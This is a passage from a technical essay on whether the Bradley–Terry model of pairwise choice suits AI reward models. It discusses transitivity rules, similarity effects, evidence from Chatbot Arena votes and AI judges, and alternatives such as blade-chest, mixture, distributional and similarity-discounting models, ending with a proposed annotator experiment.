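The best argument for the Bradley–Terry model is that weaker assumptions may be too weak to improve estimates. Shah and colleagues studied how accurately one can estimate a full table of choice probabilities from one comparison per pair. The best possible method does almost as well when one assumes only the strong rule as when one assumes a specific curve such as Bradley–Terry's, but if one assumes only the moderate or weak rule, the worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumptions.

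A wrong model can be more accurate than a flexible one when data are scarce. In the example where B and C tie, the Bradley–Terry fit is off by 6.6 percentage points for each pair, however much data we collect. The observed shares have only random error, which shrinks as the data grow. By an approximate calculation, the Bradley–Terry predictions have the smaller average squared error until there are about 15 comparisons per pair, and most reward-model datasets have far fewer.

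This is a good reason to start with the simple model, but its errors still matter. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of prompts, but errors caused by similarity all favour the same features, so collecting more prompts of the same kind won't remove them. The result for the moderate rule also concerns the worst case among all probabilities that satisfy it. A model that calculates the distance between responses from their text is far more constrained and might need much less data.

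### What would need measuring

Given those choice shares and the stated numbers of comparisons, any Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each response will rank C above B, and its predictions will change with the mix of pairs. The effect on the policy also follows by arithmetic, provided that training reaches the optimum. None of these calculations depends on whether people judge AI responses the way the inmates judged rectangles.

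To find out whether they do, researchers would need several responses to the same prompt, many comparisons of every pair, and a measure of similarity that doesn't come from the choices. To show that the resulting scores are mistaken, they would also need an independent measure of quality, as area was for the rectangles. Tasks with checkable answers could provide one, but developers also rely on human preferences for many requests that have no such answer.

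A gap as large as the one for the rectangles would usually show up with 100 comparisons per pair. But if the true share of people who prefer B to C is 52 percent, confirming that preference would take about 2,500 comparisons, just to put the result two standard errors above an even split. Reversals between such closely matched responses will be hard to detect, though each one also matters little.

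The effect on a trained policy needs a separate test, because a reward model's features may reduce the distortion or spread it to other prompts. One could train two reward models on the same prompts and responses, with the same number of comparisons but different proportions of similar pairs, then compare the policies trained with them. If choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward models could represent the true scores, the policies should differ only by chance with enough data.

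## Evidence from AI preference data, and models that relax the rule

No study seems to have varied the similarity of AI responses while holding their quality fixed, so the similarity effect remains untested in the setting that matters for reward models. Indirect evidence comes mainly from comparisons of whole AI systems, because ordinary reward-model data rarely contain several comparisons of the same response.

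### Human votes on AI systems

On the website Chatbot Arena, people see two systems' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, wanted a cheap way to find the best system, and checked which assumptions they could safely make about such votes. They looked at seven tables of vote shares:

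| Votes | Strong rule | Moderate rule | Weak rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, text | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Chatbot Arena, web search | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Chatbot Arena, questions about images | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Chatbot Arena, image generation | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena conversations | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| TigerLab, image generation | Fails | Fails | Holds |
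| TigerLab, video generation | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In every table, one system beat each of the others in a majority of votes.

The evidence against the rules is weaker than these results suggest. Gharat and colleagues applied the rules directly to the observed shares and counted a table as failing if a single triple broke the rule. The Chatbot Arena table for image generation has eight systems, which make 56 triples, and sampling error alone would probably make at least one of them break the strong rule. For the last three tables, Gharat and colleagues required only one vote per pair.

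The violations reported for the eight image generators are also small. System A beats D with 63 percent of the votes and D beats C with 52 percent, so the strong rule requires A to beat C with at least 63 percent, but A gets only 60. It would take about 2,100 votes on each pair for that three-point gap to reach two standard errors. The cycle that breaks the weak rule has winning shares of 52, 52 and 51 percent, and it takes 10,000 votes for a 51 percent share to be two standard errors above an even split.

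A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this table, with every pair weighted equally, comes within three percentage points of all 28 shares and misses by about one point on average. So Bradley–Terry can describe a table very well even when the table breaks all three rules.

That is reassuring for chatbot rankings but less so for reward models, which have to score individual answers. A chatbot's vote share averages over many prompts and voters. Two chatbots may give nearly identical answers to one prompt and very different answers to the next, so any similarity effect could average out.

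The usual tests of the weak rule assume that it holds and look for evidence against it, so with little data they usually find no violation. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that the rule fails and tests whether the data refute that assumption. If the observed shares are 60 percent for a over b, 60 percent for b over c and 69 percent for a over c, the test confirms the weak rule at the 5 percent level with about 53 comparisons per pair. Toyoda tried the test on simulated data, not on chatbot votes, and left a version for the strong rule to future work. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) estimates the probability that each of the three rules holds, but applies the method to dominance contests between animals.

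### AI judges and AI choosers

Developers often use a language model instead of a person to compare responses. There are more tests of these AI judges, but those tests don't show how human annotators choose.

Most of the tests count cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7 percent of GPT-4o's judgements of long answers, 12.2 percent of Llama-4's and 15.3 percent of Gemini-2.5's. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 percent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning made judges more accurate but also more intransitive when they ranked pairs. It also noted that nobody had assembled a dataset of intransitive human preferences to compare them with.

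Bradley–Terry scores can be useful even when judges are inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had an AI judge compare 20 systems in a round-robin tournament and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, the ranking correlated 96.4 percent with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, compared with 95.0 percent for AlpacaEval, an established automatic benchmark. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), Bradley–Terry scores predicted AI judges' held-out comparisons no worse than each pair's observed win rate did.

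The most thorough test of the strong rule uses language models' own choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

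Chawla and colleagues measured how far each triple fell short of the strong rule's minimum, then simulated choices in which each pair's share depended only on the gap between the two items' average win rates. In nearly every case, the real shortfall exceeded the simulated shortfalls, even within a single wording and order. The simulation assumes a score-difference model, which is somewhat narrower than the strong rule, but the comparison is still much better evidence than a count of violations.

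Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices. That doesn't follow from violations of strong stochastic transitivity, because moderate utility models can violate it while keeping a single ordering. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture of orderings from correlated noise, which is one form of moderate utility model.

Their factual tasks also show that a mixture can arise without different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, one of the seven models, sometimes chose as if Denver were the third-largest of the 50 cities and sometimes as if it were the 41st. Triples that included Denver broke the strong rule 13.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for all triples.

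### Scoring the pair instead of the response

One way to relax the rule is to stop giving each response a single score. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, describe the blade-chest model, in which each option has a score s and two lists of numbers, a "blade" and a "chest":

P(a,b) = logistic( chest(a)·blade(b) − blade(a)·chest(b) + s(a) − s(b) ).

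The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. If every blade and chest is zero, only the Bradley–Terry formula remains. Otherwise the model can produce cycles. For example, if each list has one number, we can draw each option as a point with its blade and chest as coordinates. Three options with equal scores, spaced evenly around a circle, beat each other in a cycle.

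General preference models for AI responses use the same kind of formula, and a neural network computes the lists from the text. These models can fit similarity effects, dominance and cycles because their predictions don't have to satisfy any of the three transitivity rules.

Makhijani and Ugander report that the blade-chest model improves only modestly on Bradley–Terry when the lists are short, but performs well when their length grows with the number of options. They also prove that no model that can produce cycles has a log-concave likelihood, the property that makes Bradley–Terry scores easy to fit because any local best fit is also the best overall. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each more than half the time. Averaging the parameters of the three pairs gives an option compared with itself, which must win exactly half the time. But log-concavity would make that probability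 at least the geometric mean of the three, which is above one half. Losing log-concavity matters less for reward models, because fitting a neural network already lacks that guarantee.

Pair scoring may also be a bigger change than the problem requires. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they are transitive. In the last section's example, where 52 percent choose B over C, scores that rank A first, B second and C third agree with every majority, but the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't produce that ranking.

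A model that scores pairs doesn't directly say which response a policy should produce. Nash learning from human feedback, a method by Munos and colleagues, answers this by treating alignment as a two-player game, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. Each player is a policy, and training looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π, π′),

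where P(π, π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. For the advisor whose three meeting places beat each other in a cycle, each two thirds of the time, the solution is to choose each place a third of the time. If B and C are the only candidates, the solution is always to produce B, which corrects the reward model's reversal. But it also means that a 52 percent majority decides every response, unless developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

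*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested a closely related voting rule on synthetic preferences. With only two options, standard training and the voting rule both gave nearly all the probability to the one the majority preferred. When a third option was added, standard training switched to the other original option, while the voting rule kept its choice. The experiment shows that the method works as intended, but it doesn't measure how often human preferences would cause such a switch.

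### Modelling different annotators

If the violations come from pooling people with different tastes, a mixture model is a more natural repair. It assumes several types of annotator, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. Chawla and colleagues use a version that also allows for random answers:

P(a,b) = sum over types k of πₖ × [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × logistic(sₖ(a) − sₖ(b)) ].

Here πₖ is the share of type k and αₖ is how often that type answers at random. For the language models' choices, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, and the gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas. Choices in the largest component, which had 59 percent of the weight, tended to favor saving children and pregnant women, while those in another, with 26 percent,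 tended to favor saving people of high status.

The main drawback is that a developer who doesn't know who made the comparisons can learn little about the types from them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone can't identify the mix of annotators, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. Procaccia and colleagues prove a related result, that even with unlimited comparisons of two responses, no method can reliably recover the average scores of two annotators. Suppose the preferred response wins 75 percent of the time overall. If both annotators choose it 75 percent of the time, the average score gap is 1.1. But one might choose it 99.9 percent of the time and the other 50.1 percent, for an average gap of about 3.5.

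Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of sorting annotators into types. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and

P(a,b) = Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ is the normal curve. A wide range warns the developer that annotators may be judging a response by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues reported that the method detected such disagreement in chatbot data, and that using it in training made a chatbot less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safety training.

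This formula can break the strong rule, but it can't represent similarity in general. In the three-response example, it could explain why A is hard to compare with C by giving C a wide range. Suppose a fourth response, D, is C with its mistake corrected, just as A is B with its mistake corrected. If similarity matters, A against B and D against C are the easy comparisons, while A against C and D against B are hard. But both ways of pairing the responses add up the same four values of σ², so if the gaps in quality are equal, the formula can't make both similar pairs easier than both dissimilar ones.

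### Discounting near-copies

Other methods deal with similarity by making near-copies count for less. Bobu and colleagues developed one called LESS in 2020 for robots that learn from human demonstrations. A person who shows a robot how to move a cup chooses one path out of many, and a lot of those paths are almost the same. LESS sets the probability of choosing path a in proportion to

e^(r(a)) / (sum over all paths x of the similarity between a and x),

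so a cluster of similar paths shares its probability instead of multiplying it. In a user study, LESS explained people's choices better than the standard model, which is Luce's rule, and it gave more accurate inferences in simple simulated tasks. The developer must choose a measure of similarity and compare each path with all the others.

LESS solves Debreu's problem of the two recordings but not Savage's problem of the pony and the bicycles, because with only two options it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding an option's similarity to itself and its similarity to the other option gives the same sum for both options, so the sums cancel.

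Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, found Debreu's problem in reward models. They trained a reward model on sets of four responses, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's responses, the model scored GPT-3.5's higher. If 70 percent of annotators prefer GPT-4's style and split evenly between its three responses, each gets about 23 percent of the choices, fewer than the 30 percent that go to the single GPT-3.5 response. When trained on pairs, the reward model ranked the two systems correctly, and Xu and colleagues describe the flaw as "not pronounced" for the usual pairwise method. They leave a fix to future work.

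Procaccia and colleagues used pairwise comparisons to test their proposal to give near-copies less weight. The annotators were language models, which compared answers to a single prompt. Adding near-copies changed the standard reward model much more than the weighted one. The method requires a measure of distance between responses, such as the distance between numerical representations of their text.

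Weighting helps less with the similarity effect. Suppose a simple version of the method counts A and B each half as much as C because they resemble each other. B must then beat C more than 56 percent of the time, rather than 59 percent, to get the higher score. A preference of 52 percent is still reversed, because the weights change how much each opponent counts but not how easy each comparison is.

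### A reward model with distances

A moderate utility model would address that directly while still giving each response a single score. Developers could compute the distances between responses from their text and train the policy on the scores as they do now. There seems to be no published reward model of this kind for AI responses.

In the earlier example of clearer wording and a better approach, both improvements would get the same credit if the distance were about 2.4 times as large for the dissimilar pairs. But the distance would have to reflect what annotators find hard to compare. Two answers can differ by one word and contradict each other, or share few words and give the same advice. If developers let the model learn the distance freely from one comparison per prompt, it could fit almost any result by treating the comparison as hard.

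The repair would also be wrong if the third of annotators who choose C over A really wanted a different kind of answer. Dividing by a large distance would treat their choices as hesitation and increase A's lead.

### An experiment to tell similarity from disagreement

The four responses A, B, C and D would make a good test of the strong rule. A and D are good answers that take different approaches. B is a copy of A with one mistake added, and C is a copy of D with one mistake added. If an annotator picks A over B more often than A over C, the strong rule implies that C is better than B, so the annotator must pick D over B at least as often as D over C. Similarity predicts that the annotator will pick D over C more often, because C and D are similar. The test works even if one mistake is more serious than the other, and nobody has to compare B with C.

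Group data wouldn't be enough, as this example shows:

| | A over B | D over C | A over C | D over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who finds dissimilar answers hard to compare | 85% | 85% | 67% | 67% |
| Annotator who likes the first approach | 85% | 85% | 98% | 36% |
| Annotator who likes the second approach | 85% | 85% | 36% | 98% |
| Average of the last two | 85% | 85% | 67% | 67% |

The last two annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but their average is identical to the choices of the first.

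For the 18-point gaps to reach two standard errors on one prompt, an annotator would have to judge each pair about 43 times, and by then would surely remember the answers. Having annotators judge each pair twice, across many prompts, would be more practical. The first annotator would repeat their choice between A and C only 56 percent of the time, whereas the other two would do so 75 percent of the time on average. With 100 repeated comparisons, that difference is almost four standard errors.

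People seem to vary enough in their judgements for this to work. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements of AI responses after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74 percent where they had first called one response much better, and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which was also an option. A new experiment should force a choice between the two responses. It should also leave a similar gap between sessions, because people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

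To separate similarity from dominance, researchers could also include copies that trade one strength for another, such as a shorter version that leaves out a useful example, and pairs in which one answer is better in every respect but takes a different approach.
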